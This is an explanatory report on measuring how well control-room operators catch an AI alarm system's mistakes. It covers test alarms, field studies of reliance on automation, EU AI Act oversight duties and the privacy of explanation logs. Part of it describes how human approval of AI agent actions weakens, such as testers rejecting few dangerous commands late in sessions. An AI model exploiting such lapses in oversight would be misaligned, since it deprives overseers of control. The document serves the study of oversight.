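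Even with perfect reviewers, a small sample gives a vague answer. Suppose experts review 100 random alarms and find 20 wrong labels, of which operators had accepted 12, or 60%. The Wilson interval, which Korom and colleagues also used for their error rates, suits small samples like this. With *p* = 0.60, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.696 / 1.192 = 0.584

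half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.235 / 1.192 = 0.197

The 95% interval for the share of the AI's mistakes that operators catch runs from 39% to 78%, so the company can't tell whether they catch more than half. Narrowing the margin of error to about 10 points would take roughly 90 wrong labels. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, experts would have to review about 4,500 alarms to find them.

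Agweyu and colleagues report a real figure close to this one. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had asked for the AI's advice, and judged the advice harmful in 115. Clinicians had fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of those cases and partly adopted it in 42, a total of 58% (interval 49% to 67%). They didn't accept everything the AI advised, since they changed nothing in response to it in 62% of all the consultations. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients. The button in these clinics gave advice without reasons, so we can't tell from the 58% whether explanations help.

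### Test alarms among real ones

Test cases with known answers make up for the shortage of confirmed errors. Airport security already uses them, with X-ray software that inserts images of weapons into scans of real bags. The control room could add old alarms from another plant, each with the label the AI originally gave it, but it must never change the label on a live alarm.

The software should block any shutdown or call-out that a test would trigger, and tell the operator about the test as soon as they have made their decision. It should hold tests back whenever several alarms are waiting, and let a supervisor stop them at any time. Gas alarms should be tested only in the simulator, because a fictional leak could delay the response to a real one.

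Operators should know that tests occur, but not when, and the company should agree on the rules with their representatives beforehand. Knowing about the tests may make operators more careful than usual, so the share of mistakes they catch in tests probably overstates the share they would otherwise catch. Because all teams get the same tests, comparisons between teams are more reliable than the rates themselves. Some tests should carry correct labels, or operators will learn to reject anything that looks like a test.

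One wrongly labelled test per operator per week would give each row of the schedule about 640 decisions in two months. With the intracluster correlation of 0.10 used earlier, these are equivalent to about 380 independent decisions, enough to detect differences of roughly 10 points. The −20 and +12 in the example would be detectable, while the −8 would be borderline. Lasting differences between teams would reduce the precision further.

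### Signallers, programmers and other users at work

The field evidence closest to the control room comes from the railways. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 experienced British signallers who worked with software that sets routes for trains. A researcher recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes, then gave them a trust questionnaire. Signallers who intervened least reported trusting the software more and understanding it better than those who intervened most. Their ratings of its competence, which laboratory studies had found especially important, did not differ significantly.

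Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more for trust in real safety-critical systems than reliability or competence. They compared only eight signallers who intervened little with five who intervened a lot. They tested 19 statements for each of three kinds of activity, making 57 comparisons, of which about three should look significant by chance. Nine did, which suggests a real pattern but leaves individual results doubtful.

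A generally good opinion of the software may also explain some of the answers. Signallers who seldom intervened were more likely to agree that it gives explicit information on its intended actions, although it doesn't indicate which route it will set. Nobody judged whether the interventions were right, so the study can't show whether the trusting signallers relied on the software appropriately. One signaller, observed on two trouble-free days at the same workstation, intervened far more on one day than the other, so a single shift is a poor measure of how much an operator relies on automation.

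People who approve the actions of AI agents do a more repetitive version of the operator's task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Users who approve nearly every request aren't necessarily careless, because most commands are safe.

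Anthropic therefore ran a test with a known answer, in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command per session, which the software never ran. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a plausible reason, though testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, a drop this large is a good reason for the company to place test alarms late in shifts as well as early.

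Logs from the same product show that users give up case-by-case approval more often as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*), and the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions (Resilient Cyber, *The Human in the Loop Illusion*). Growing trust is one explanation, but The Decoder also mentions more ambitious tasks and a better product, and users who disliked the agent may have left before their 750th session.

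Surveys make checking look more common. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 56 health professionals who regularly used generative AI said they checked 70% of its outputs line by line. Those who trusted its accuracy more reported checking less. These self-reports are less reliable than a log of what people opened.

Consumers check even less often. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI summary, and people clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

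The company shouldn't expect a request rate of 1%. Someone searching for a recipe has no duty to check the summary and loses little if it is wrong, while an operator is responsible for the decision. Opening a cited source also takes the reader to another website, whereas the "Why?" panel opens beside the alarm. Chapekis and colleagues counted clicks on only the first three sources, and their data don't show whether the summaries were right. Still, the study suggests that people may seldom open supporting evidence even when it is available.

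### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

The EU AI Act may make some of these measurements relevant to regulators. It treats AI as high-risk when the AI is a safety component in running critical infrastructure such as gas, water or electricity supply. The company's alarm system could fall into this category. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

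These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

A high trust score would not show that the company complies with Article 14. The article concerns what overseers can understand and do, not how they feel about the system, and high trust may even be a symptom of automation bias. In the simulator, over-reliance rose along with average trust. A "Why?" button could help operators interpret labels, but providing one doesn't prove that it helps. Better evidence would include how often operators reject labels known to be wrong, whether they can explain where the AI tends to fail, and whether they have the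 time and authority to override it. The Act sets no maximum over-reliance rate, so even these results would support a case for compliance but not prove it.

### Request logs and staff surveillance

A log of explanation requests also records when each operator felt unsure. A manager could read many requests as incompetence and few as carelessness. Once operators suspect this, they will request explanations to look diligent or avoid them to look confident, and the log will no longer measure their need for explanations.

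Penda's rollout shows how giving clinicians their own figures can change their behaviour. Korom and colleagues describe the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with the AI's most serious warning still in place. Penda told each clinician their own rate and their rank among colleagues. Together with coaching and faster software, this helped bring the rate down from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the warnings.

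The measure counts agreement with the AI, whether or not the AI is right. Physicians found no clinically meaningful error in about a third of the treatments that clinicians left in red, so some clinicians who ignored a warning were probably right. If the control room ranked operators by how often they accepted labels, it would pressure them to agree with the AI, even though it employs them to disagree when necessary.

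The company can measure the button's effect without giving managers anyone's record. A separate research team can hold the logs and report results only for groups. Storing the logs under pseudonyms lets the team follow the same operator over time. Haddad and colleagues similarly used pseudonymous identifiers to analyze data from users who had opted in, and left the identifiers out of the data they published. Pseudonyms protect operators less well in a control room, where anyone with the shift roster can work out who handled an alarm at 3:10 on Tuesday morning. The research team should therefore remove exact times before sharing data, and delete the key linking pseudonyms to names when the study ends.

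Consent is a weak safeguard by itself, because employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. The company should tell operators what it records, for how long and for what purpose, and rule out using request logs in appraisals and discipline. The AI Act lists AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so software that used AI to score operators from these logs could fall under the Act. The company and the operators' representatives need to agree in advance what happens if the research team finds an operator repeatedly accepting dangerous labels. Extra simulator training would protect the plant without making every press of the button a risk to the operator's job.
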